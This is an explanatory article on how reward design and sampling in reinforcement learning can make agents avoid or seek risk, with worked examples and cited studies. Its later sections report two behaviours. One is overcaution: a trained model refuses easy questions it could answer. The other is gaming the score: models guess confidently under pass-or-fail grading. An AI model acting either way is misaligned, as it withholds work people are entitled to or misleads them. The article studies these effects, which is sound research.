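# How scoring failed attempts as zero can make learning agents avoid risk

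## Background: rewards, risk and the score given to failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. In many of these tasks an attempt either succeeds or fails, and someone has to choose the reward for a failed attempt, which is usually zero.

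Designers who score failure as zero do not intend to teach the agent caution. But an agent trained this way may settle on actions that succeed reliably and achieve little, and pass over actions that fail often but would achieve more on average. It is hard to tell whether the zero score causes this, because standard training aims for the highest average reward and does not account for risk.

### Rewards and what they stand for

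A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities, such as taking one action 80% of the time and another 20%. Some tasks end after a single action. Others run for many steps, and the sum of the rewards along the way is called the return (often with later rewards counting for less). Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so the same policy can bring different returns on different runs. The standard aim is the highest average return. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal amounts to maximizing the average of some cumulative reward, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

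The set-up for language models is often simple. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, and a verifier checks whether the answer is correct. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. Training maximizes the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference policy, such as an earlier version of the model. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar set-up in which a wrong answer typically receives 0 or −1. The failure mark is the reward for a failed attempt, whatever its value.

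A reward is a stand-in for something the designer wants. Bowling and colleagues separately consider the case in which a designer has the goal and a learning agent maximizes the reward signal it receives from the designer. In that case, an action's marked value, which is the average reward the agent receives for it, can differ from its true value, which is its average worth to the designer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the usual premise that raising the average of a good substitute reward should also raise the average of the real one. It also notes that an ideal reward for mathematics or programming would distinguish a fully correct output from a partly correct one, which a scale with only 1 and 0 cannot do.

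### A safe action and a risky action

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.4 every time. The risky action succeeds 30% of the time and scores zero when it fails. The better choice depends on what a success is worth and on whether a failed attempt is really worth nothing.

| Worth of a success | True worth of a failure | Marked value of the risky action | True value of the risky action | Better action |
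|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Safe |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | Risky |
| 4/3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Equal on average |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Risky |

The marked value is 0.3 times the reward for a success, since failures add nothing. The true value also includes what the failures are worth. If a failed attempt is worth 0.2, perhaps because it produced half of a usable program, the 70% of attempts that fail add 0.14 that the marked value omits.

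### Two ways of learning

The agent starts without knowing any of these averages. In one family of methods, it keeps an estimate of each action's value. After the nth try of an action, the agent moves its estimate a fraction 1/n of the way towards the latest reward, which makes the estimate the plain average of all the rewards from that action so far. Suppose a success gives a reward of 2. If the first risky attempt fails, the estimate is 0. If the next one succeeds, the estimate rises to 1, and over many tries it approaches 0.6. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but it should occasionally try the others in case an estimate is wrong.

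Policy-gradient methods change the action probabilities directly. After an attempt, the agent calculates the advantage, which is the reward minus a reference level, commonly the average reward of other attempts. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and the strength of the update is proportional to the size of the advantage. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the direction of the update for language models as the average of A × ∇ log π, where A is the advantage, π is the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, and ∇ log π is the change in the model's parameters that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest.

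Suppose the agent in the example currently chooses each action half of the time and a success is worth 2. Its average reward is then 0.5. A safe attempt scores 0.4, so its advantage is −0.1. A failed risky attempt has an advantage of −0.5, and a successful one has +1.5. Seven in ten risky attempts fail and make the risky action less likely, but the three successes have a larger combined effect. The average advantage of a risky attempt is 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.1, so on average the agent moves towards the risky action even though most risky attempts score zero.

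### Attitudes to risk

Risk here means spread in the payoff. The simplest measure is the variance, the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. The safe action has a variance of zero. When a success is worth 2, the risky action pays either 2 or 0 and has a mean of 0.6, so its variance is 0.3 × 1.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.84. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.92, and is in the same units as the payoff.

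A risk-neutral agent ranks actions by average payoff and ignores the spread. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2019) starts from the most common definition of risk aversion in economics: preferring an action to any other with the same average benefit and more variance. Someone who would rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100 is risk-averse about money in this sense. The version of the example in which a success pays 4/3 is the same test, because both actions average 0.4 and differ only in spread. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) describes a risk-averse policy as one that accepts a more certain payoff even when it may be lower on average. A risk-seeking policy accepts a less certain payoff for the chance of a high one.

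Designers can build in such attitudes deliberately. Shen and colleagues discuss a rule that scores an action by (1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × reward)). For small λ, this is close to the average reward plus a term proportional to λ times the variance, so a negative λ penalizes spread and a positive λ favours it. With λ = −1, the risky action with a possible reward of 2 scores 0.30, below the safe action's 0.40, although the risky action's average reward is 0.60. With λ = +1, the risky action scores 1.07. Other rules are based only on the bad outcomes. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) mentions Conditional Value-at-Risk, which concentrates on the lower tail of the returns.

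Deliberate caution of this kind measurably lowers the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) compares a risk-neutral and a risk-averse agent on an eight-stage assignment problem with jobs of random value, over 10,000 test runs. The risk-averse agent had an average reward of 2.432, compared with 2.449 for the risk-neutral agent, and a standard deviation of 0.585, compared with 0.608. In a second version, where the rewards themselves were drawn at random, the average was about 1% lower for a similarly small reduction in spread. The paper attributes the small differences to the problem, which leaves little room for controlling risk. The designers chose this trade-off, whereas induced risk aversion is a preference for safe actions that arises from the scoring or the learning process without anyone having specified it.

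### Why a zero should not be enough

Average reward is a risk-neutral yardstick, and the policy-gradient rule inherits this. Suppose the agent keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way (the softmax function). If p is the current probability of the risky action, then the average change in its score is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (marked value of risky − marked value of safe).

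The variance does not appear in the average update, so it does not shift that update towards the safe action. It does make individual updates noisier, which can matter to a learner with few attempts.

A failure score of zero is low only relative to the rewards for other outcomes. In a one-step task like this one, adding 10 to every reward raises both averages by 10 and leaves their ranking unchanged. Engineers tend to worry instead that agents will take too much risk. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, warns that maximizing the average alone may produce policies that do well on average but are highly unreliable in practice.

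This neutrality toward risk also follows from the axioms that justify using average reward. Under one of them, independence, mixing each of two options with the same third option should not change which of the two is preferable. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a person who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives, since people who care about risk as such often violate it.

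In tasks with several steps, a further obstacle is that a risk-averse agent's best action can depend on what it received earlier. Bowling and colleagues give a small example in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between an action that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result makes the total exactly 1 every time. The second strategy is better if the agent's score is its average total minus a penalty of more than 2 points per unit of variance. No reward that depends only on the latest step can produce this behaviour in an agent that maximizes the average total. The designer would have to make the reward depend on the earlier result as well.

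Training of this kind is risk-neutral in the marked rewards, but not necessarily in anything the designer cares about, and much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. Suppose the reward is the square root of the money earned. The coin flip between $0 and $100 then has a marked value of 5, and a certain $50 has a marked value of about 7.1. An agent that doesn't mind spread in its rewards will take the $50 every time, and will seem risk-averse to anyone who watches only the money.

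### Three possible sources of timid choice

If scoring failure as zero does not make an agent cautious by itself, some other factor must combine with it to do so. There are three candidates, and an experiment that does not separate them gives little evidence about the cause.

The marks may differ from the true value of the outcomes, as in the table's case where a failure is worth 0.2 but is marked zero. An agent that learned perfectly from these marks would choose the safe action, because the risky action is marked at 0.30 and the safe one at 0.40. The designer would have been better off with the risky action, whose true value is 0.44. Longer training only makes the agent more certain that the safe action is better.

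An agent may also avoid risk because it tries a failed action too few times. Suppose the scores are accurate and a success scores 2, which gives the risky action the higher average, 0.6. The agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher estimate. In 70% of cases, its single risky attempt fails, its estimate for that action stays at 0, and it never makes the further attempts that would correct the estimate. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

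The remaining candidate is the training rule, which may distort the comparison even when the scores are right and the samples plentiful. Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a rule in 2002 that is designed to do this, and Shen and colleagues include it as a special case of their own. It multiplies the difference between the reward and the current estimate by 1 − κ when the reward is higher and by 1 + κ when it is lower. With κ = 0.5 and a success worth 2, the estimate for the risky action settles where 0.3 × 0.5 × (2 − m) equals 0.7 × 1.5 × m, which is at m = 0.25. The true average is 0.6, and more experience will not correct the estimate. In this example, any κ above roughly 0.26 makes the agent prefer the safe action. For induced risk aversion, the question is whether ordinary training rules contain a similar but unintended bias. One possible example is GRPO, a method for language models that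 compares several attempts at the same task and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Bad bets and lost variety

An agent that keeps choosing the safe action may be right to do so. If a success is truly worth 1 and a failure 0, a risky action that succeeds 30% of the time is worth 0.3 on average, and a risk-neutral agent should decline it when the safe action is worth more. To show whether the choice is right, a study has to report the true average value of each action as well as how often the agent chooses the safe one.

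Philosophers have met the same difficulty in judging whether people are averse to risk. Stefánsson and Bradley retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to stake it on an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler replies that he has trained himself out of any such attitude, and that a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example of two people who prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than a cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Their choices are identical, so an observer has to know what the cups are worth to each of them before calling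 either one averse to risk. Judging risk aversion is easier in one respect with an artificial agent, because an experimenter can set the payoffs and vary them.

Training can also narrow an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to spread. *F-GRPO*, whose subtitle warns against letting a policy "Learn the Obvious and Forget the Rare", uses a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Suppose two methods of solving a problem each work 60% of the time, so their rewards have the same average and the same variance, 0.24. If the model uses one method more often at the start, that method will produce more of the successes and be reinforced more, and the model may stop using the other. The model has then lost something useful, particularly if the rare method would have solved problems that the common one cannot. But it has not become risk-averse, because neither method was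 safer than the other. Evidence of induced risk aversion would have to show that training suppresses actions with a wide spread more than equally good, equally rare actions with a narrow one.

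## When the scores themselves undervalue risky actions

The scores are easier to examine than the other possible causes of risk avoidance, because the analysis needs no theory of how agents learn. If an agent already knows the average reward of every action, always takes the action with the highest average, and still makes the wrong choice, the scores caused the error.

### The condition for a reversal

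Suppose the risky action succeeds with probability p. A success is worth v to the designer and a failure is worth f, but the agent receives m for a success and zero for a failure. The safe action pays s, which is also its true value. The risky action then has a marked value of p × m and a true value of p × v + (1 − p) × f. The agent wrongly chooses the safe action when

p × m < s < p × v + (1 − p) × f.

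The true value exceeds the marked value by p × (v − m) + (1 − p) × f, where p is the chance of success, v − m is the value missing from the mark for a success, and f is the value missing from the mark for a failure. The rarer success is, the more the mark for failure matters. When p is 0.3, marking a success 0.1 too low lowers the action's marked value by 0.03, while marking a failure 0.1 too low lowers it by 0.07.

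The condition holds in the earlier example, where a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0.2 but scores zero, because 0.30 < 0.40 < 0.44. If a failure were worth less than about 0.14, the scores would still be inaccurate, but the safe action would be the right one.

A zero for failure does no harm here if the designer lowers the other scores to match. Subtracting 0.2 from every score gives 0.8 for a success, zero for a failure and 0.2 for the safe action, so the risky action has the higher expected score, 0.24 to 0.20. Raising only the score for success works less well. A score of 1.47 would give this risky action its true value of 0.44, but it would value an action that succeeds 60% of the time at 0.88, when its true value is 0.68.

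The bias is also against actions that fail often, which are not always the ones whose outcomes vary widely. An action that yields either 0.5 or 1.5, and never counts as a failure, is not undervalued. The bias resembles risk aversion only where the actions with widely varying outcomes are also the ones that fail most.

Scores can instead undervalue successes. Suppose a success is worth 2 but the scale stops at 1, and a failure is worth nothing. The risky action's true value is 0.60, but its scored value is again 0.30. Partial credit for failures would be the wrong remedy, because each worthless failure would need a score of 0.43 to bring the average up to 0.60, and an action that always failed would then score higher than the safe one.

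A failed attempt can also be useful because the agent learns from it. Suppose a safe action scores 0.4 each round, while a risky option has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it always scores 1, and a 70% chance of being bad, in which case it always scores 0. An agent with two rounds can try the risky option first, then repeat it if it succeeds or switch to the safe action if it fails. Its average total is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88, compared with 0.80 for taking the safe action twice. Trying the risky option lowers the average score by 0.10 in the first round but raises it by 0.18 in the second. Over ten rounds, the average total is 5.52 with the risky option first and 4.00 with only the safe action.

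Whether the zero misleads the agent in this case depends on how much of the future its reward includes. The agent will learn to try the risky option if it can remember the first result and its training counts the total over both rounds. If the training counts only the current round, the agent compares 0.30 with 0.40 and chooses the safe option. It also chooses the safe option if the benefit goes to someone else, such as another agent that reads the record of the failed attempt. If each attempt had its own independent 30% chance, the agent would learn nothing from a failure. It would then be right to stay safe, because a risky attempt followed by a safe one would bring an average of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for two safe attempts.

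### What two marks leave out

Many tests have only two marks, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It may seem that a designer could offset the loss of detail by making the agent bolder, but within standard decision theory this is impossible. An expected-utility agent converts each reward into a utility, u, and ranks actions by their average utility. With two marks, an action that passes with probability p has an average utility of

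p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0) = u(0) + p × (u(1) − u(0)).

As long as the agent prefers a 1 to a 0, this rises with p and depends on nothing else about the action. Cautious and bold agents therefore rank all actions in the same order, by their chance of passing. Given a choice between a 50% chance of a result worth 0.5 and a 30% chance of a result worth 2, they all choose the first, even though its expected value is 0.25 and the second's is 0.60. Changing an agent's attitude to risk would not change this choice, because the rewards don't reflect the size of a success.

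The result does not cover every rule that could be called risk-averse. For example, an agent might score each action by its average reward minus twice the variance. A 30% chance of a pass then scores 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, which is below the 0 for a certain fail. This rule is not an average of utilities, and few designers would want it.

A pass-or-fail test also has to score the safe action in the running example as 0 or 1, which can make the agent too cautious or too reckless, depending on where the designer sets the passing threshold. If a result worth 0.4 passes, the safe action scores 1 every time and no risky action can have a higher average score, not even one with a 99% chance of a result worth 100. If a result worth 0.4 fails, the safe action scores 0 and the agent prefers any action with some chance of passing. It will then take the risky action even when a success is worth only 1,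 giving up a certain 0.40 for an average of 0.30.

### When a failure ends the task

In tasks with many steps, a failure often ends the run, as when a walking robot falls over and an engineer resets it. The agent then loses the rewards it could have collected afterwards, which can be a much larger penalty than the zero itself.

Suppose a success gives a reward of 2, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. If play continues after a failure, always taking the risky action is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, and always taking the safe action is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4. If a failure ends the run, only the 30% of attempts that succeed lead to another step. The value V of the risky action then satisfies V = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.82, while the safe action is still worth 4. The reward for a success would have to be more than 9.7 to justify the risk, compared with 1.33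 when play continues.

This caution is correct if the failure would also end the task in real use. A robot that breaks when it falls, for example, can't earn any more reward. But if the robot could have got up again and the engineer ended the run only for convenience, the agent is avoiding a loss that does not exist outside training.

Ending the run on failure can also push the agent towards risk. Suppose a success earns 1 and each step carries a penalty of 0.5, perhaps to encourage speed. The safe action now loses 0.1 per step and the risky one loses 0.2 on average. Staying safe forever is worth −1, but taking the risky action until it fails is worth about −0.27, because failure stops the penalties. The agent therefore prefers the risky action, even though it loses more per step. Without the penalty, the agent would have stayed safe, since the safe action would be worth 4 and the risky one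 about 0.41. Adding the same amount to every reward can therefore change the ranking of actions when the agent's choices affect how long the run lasts.

### Losses that the marks hide

The value of a failure, f, can also be negative. If a success is worth 2 and each failure does damage worth 0.5, the risky action has a true value of 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. Marking failures as zero leaves out the damage, so the marked value stays at 0.60 and the agent chooses the risky action when it should take the safe 0.40. Economists call it limited liability when a decision-maker keeps the gains but doesn't bear the full losses.

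*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses it together with the threat of being stopped. Its model is a survival bandit, a task in which an agent with a limited budget repeatedly chooses among the same actions. Gains add to the budget and losses reduce it. The task ends when the budget reaches zero, so the agent can never lose more than it has left. The agent aims to maximise its average total reward over a fixed number of rounds, with no instruction about risk.

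One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has one exchange left and a budget of 10.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with losses cut at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
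| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the highest true average, but the assistant gives the extremely detailed one because a loss of 100 counts no more against it than a loss of 10. The floor in this example is the remaining budget. With a floor at zero, the averages would be 1, 9 and 9.5, and the assistant would make the same choice.

Running out of budget when more rounds remain also means losing future rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small budget can favour survival when many rounds remain and gamble when few do. With a large enough budget, it takes the action with the highest average reward. In the assistant example, a low budget and a long conversation lead the agent to ask for more detail and build patience slowly. A heavier penalty for the worst outcome would not stop the gambling, since an assistant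 with 10 left loses exactly 10 whether the penalty is −100 or −1,000. The designer would have to raise the reward for a reply that can't lead to that outcome, such as the request for more detail.

The same paper includes a small test on language models. A player starts with $1 and chooses between a coin that always pays $1 and one that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Over three rounds, the best strategy starts with the gamble and ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 after a safe start. Over ten rounds, starting safe is better. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the gamble in the short game and the safe coin in the long one. Two models without extended reasoning chose the safe coin in both, and so did the reasoning models in the short game when the prompt told them to answer quickly. The researchers present this as a qualitative check,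 and a correct choice didn't always come from correct reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in the long game, but it counted the full $10 loss even in the last round, ignoring the limit on losses.

### Scoring "I don't know"

When a language model is unsure of an answer, it can guess, which is risky, or say that it does not know, which is safe. If a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They argue that this helps to explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

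The usual remedy is to score a wrong answer lower than abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a guess that is right with probability p is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is positive only when p is above L / (1 + L), so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, above 75% if it is 3 and above 90% if it is 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question itself. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that the penalty is equivalent to giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and L / (1 + L) for abstaining. Here too, failure can score zero if the safe action's score is set correctly against it.

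Telling models about the penalty has had limited success. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 leading models of penalties as high as 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 4,326 factual questions and found that they abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The two studies used different questions and models, which may explain the different results.

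The 2026 study also shows that the choice of score can change which system looks better. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated the scoring rule, which deducted 1 point for a wrong answer, the check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Training with a third mark changes behaviour much more. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with GRPO under two scoring rules. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, and the other differed only in giving abstentions 0. Llama 3.1 8B was tested on four sets of questions without access to documents. Under the two-mark rule, it answered an average of 36.7% correctly and 63.3% wrongly. Under the three-mark rule, it answered 31.0% correctly and 20.5% wrongly,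 and abstained on most of the rest. The two-mark rule removed abstentions because it gave them the same score as errors. Scoring both as 0 instead of −1 would have ranked the responses in the same way.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead gave 1 for a correct answer or an abstention, and 0 for an error. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Abstaining on every question would have earned full marks, so the scoring alone does not explain why the model still answered the others.

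Large penalties can make a model abstain more often than the scoring justifies. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20 points per error. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle and so averaged zero. Yet the model trained with a penalty of 10 still scored 0.559 when tested with a penalty of 20, so training at 20 had failed to find a much better policy that was available.

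*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such collapses. The researchers trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. In all three runs, its median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so the penalties on those questions had taught the model to refuse in general.

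Once the model almost never answers, it can hardly learn to start again. The average update contains the factor p × (1 − p), where p is now the probability of answering, so the update is close to zero when p is. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model contains the same factor, so it does not pull the model back either. A larger model recovered in the only run the researchers tried, but only after more than 6,000 steps. They had chosen the mixture of questions to meet the conditions of their theory, so the experiment shows that the collapse can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

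Reports from other training runs are mixed. *KARL* (2026) describes a collapse into abstention with marks of +1, 0 and −1, but Wei and colleagues used the same marks without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that the choice of training questions may explain why some runs avoid the collapse, since their theory predicts one only when the model would lose points by answering everything.

They also show that GRPO can change the effective penalty for a wrong answer from the one the designer set. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one answer and seven abstentions, which score zero. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, training favours answering at any confidence above 50%, although a penalty of 9 should favour answering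 only above 90%.

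## Proofs that learning from samples can favour safe actions

An agent can be too cautious even when every score is accurate. In the running example with a success worth 2, accurate scores average 0.6 for the risky action and 0.4 for the safe one, which ranks them correctly. But the agent has to estimate these averages from the rewards it receives, and its estimates determine which action it tries next. Several proofs show that this loop can favour the safe action.

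### How an unlucky start becomes permanent

A greedy learner tries each action once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far. In the 70% of cases where its first attempt at the risky action fails, it never tries that action again. It can still abandon the risky action if the first attempt succeeds. The success puts the estimate at 2, but four failures in a row lower it to 2/5 = 0.4, level with the safe action, and a fifth takes it below.

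We can find the overall chance of giving up by counting how far the risky action is ahead of the safe one in total reward, in units of 0.4. Each success adds 4 to the count and each failure subtracts 1, and the learner drops the risky action when the count goes below zero. If q is the chance that the count ever falls by one, then q = 0.7 + 0.3 × q⁵, because either the next attempt fails, or it succeeds and the count then has to fall by five. The solution below 1 is about 0.80, so about four in five greedy learners settle permanently on the worse action. More trials at the start would help, since only 15% of learners have an estimate below 0.4 after ten risky attempts.

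Learners come to favour the safe action because they stop taking a risky action they underestimate, and so receive no evidence that they were wrong. If they overestimate it, they keep taking it and discover the mistake. The book chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) compares this to how people go back to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had one poor meal. The name comes from a cat described by Mark Twain. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells it, the cat sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

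Denrell and March show that the bias works against novel actions as well as risky ones. It weakens when the learner adapts more slowly, chooses less precisely or remembers less reliably, but such a learner also stays longer with actions that really are poor.

The asymmetry arises only if the learner sees just the rewards of the actions it takes. Denrell developed the formal theory in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), which predicts that people take more risks when they can see the payoffs they passed up. This suggests a way to test why a learner avoids a risky action. Showing it what the action would have scored in every round should help if it gave up too early, but not if the scores themselves undervalue the action.

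### Trying an action less often

The bias can appear even when a learner only takes a smaller sample of an action it likes less, without abandoning it completely. Denrell (2024) gives an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, where payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Its final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

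This happens because the first impression keeps more weight when fewer payoffs follow it. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten further payoffs dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, a single further payoff leaves the expected final average at −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the expected final average is too low overall. Denrell proves that this holds for any payoff distribution, provided that a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. If a better impression leads to a smaller sample, the bias is upward.

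The same sampling plan lowers the learner's estimate of the risky action's value in the running example. Suppose the learner makes two risky attempts, then ten more if at least one succeeded or one more if neither did. Its final estimate averages 0.45, below the true value of 0.60. About 41% of learners end up with an estimate below the safe action's 0.40, compared with 25% if every learner made twelve attempts.

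*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a related result for a broad class of algorithms that favour actions that have done well. At any fixed time, the expected sample average of every action is at or below its true mean. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the net bias can be positive if the data also determine when the experiment stops and which action the analyst reports. The sample average of the winning action may therefore be too high, even though the learner underestimates each action on average.

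### What happens to a Bayesian learner

Plain averaging ignores sample size, so one might expect a more sophisticated learner to avoid the problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good the action might be, and updates it by the rules of probability. Denrell proves that such learners are unbiased as a group, meaning that their average belief after sampling equals the mean of the prior.

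He also proves, for normal distributions, that most of them end up with a belief below the prior mean if higher initial beliefs lead to larger samples. In simulations with the same sampling plan (two, then ten or one), 53.4% did so when the payoffs had a variance of 1, and 57.7% when the variance was 5. The low beliefs are more numerous but less extreme, because they rest on smaller samples.

Denrell's abstract describes this as most Bayesian learners underestimating the action's expected value, which is easy to misread. The theorem compares beliefs with the prior mean, not with the true value of the action each learner faces. In the normal case, that true value is equally likely to lie above or below the learner's final belief under any sampling plan, so exactly half of these learners underestimate the true value of their own action.

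A well-calibrated learner can still give up on a good action. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* shows that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure payoff to a symmetric gamble with the same average, even when it learns optimally. If the safe action's value is already known, taking it brings no new information, so a learner that switches to it after bad luck has no reason to switch back. *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* similarly finds that people can form biased judgments even when they process their information perfectly and know how the sample came about. Some overly cautious choices therefore result from not testing forever, and a better learning rule would not remove them all.

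### When recent rewards count for more

Many learners move their estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reward, so recent rewards count for more than they would in a plain average. They often choose by the softmax rule, which picks the risky action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (x − s))). Here x is the estimate for the risky action, s is the value of the safe one, and β measures how strongly the learner favours the higher estimate.

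The bias in this kind of learner has an exact formula when payoffs are normally distributed. Counted attempt by attempt, the estimate x fluctuates around the true average μ with a variance of ασ² / (2 − α), where σ² is the variance of the payoffs. The number of rounds until the next risky attempt averages 1 + e^(β × (s − x)), so low estimates last longer than high ones. In the long run, the proportion of rounds in which the learner takes the risky action is 1 divided by the average wait:

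1 / (1 + e^(−β(μ − s) + β²ασ² / (2(2 − α)))).

The first term in the exponent makes the learner more likely to take the risky action when that action has the higher average. The second term always makes the risky action less likely, and its effect grows with the variance. If the two averages are equal, only the second term remains, so the learner takes the risky action less than half of the time.

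This penalty can make a learner prefer the safe action even when the risky one has a higher average payoff. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) applies Denrell's condition to a safe payoff of 1 and a risky payoff with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. In this case, the learner ends up preferring the safe action whenever α × (β + 1) is greater than 2. With β = 5, it takes the risky action 86% of the time if α is 0.1, but only 16% of the time if α is 0.5.

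The payoffs in the running example are 2 and 0 rather than normally distributed, but the same reasoning about waiting times applies. A softmax learner with β = 5 that knew the true averages would take the risky action 73% of the time. One that learns with α = 0.1 takes it 62% of the time, and one with α = 0.5 only 32%. Further experience doesn't help, because an estimate with a fixed α keeps fluctuating.

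The distribution of a gamble's payoffs also matters. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* finds that learners can become risk-seeking when the payoffs are negatively skewed, meaning that the action usually does slightly better than its average and occasionally much worse. For example, an action that yields 0.44 nine times in ten, and nothing otherwise, averages about 0.4, yet 90% of learners prefer it to the safe action after one try. An action that rarely succeeds has the opposite skew, so most learners get a bad first impression of it.

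### Epsilon-greedy learning

Exploration is the usual way to stop a greedy learner from giving up for good. An epsilon-greedy algorithm takes the action with the highest average so far with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. In *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, Haupt and Narayanan (2026) prove that this algorithm can still favour safe actions. The paper revises their 2024 article in *Games and Economic Behavior*.

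They define an algorithm's attitude to risk by how it chooses among actions with the same average payoff. In the long run, a risk-neutral algorithm chooses all such actions equally often, and a risk-averse one chooses the less risky actions more often. An algorithm is perfectly risk-averse if its probability of choosing the least risky action approaches 1. One action is less risky than another with the same average payoff if every decision-maker who values each extra unit of reward no more than the last likes it at least as much as the other, and some such decision-makers prefer it.

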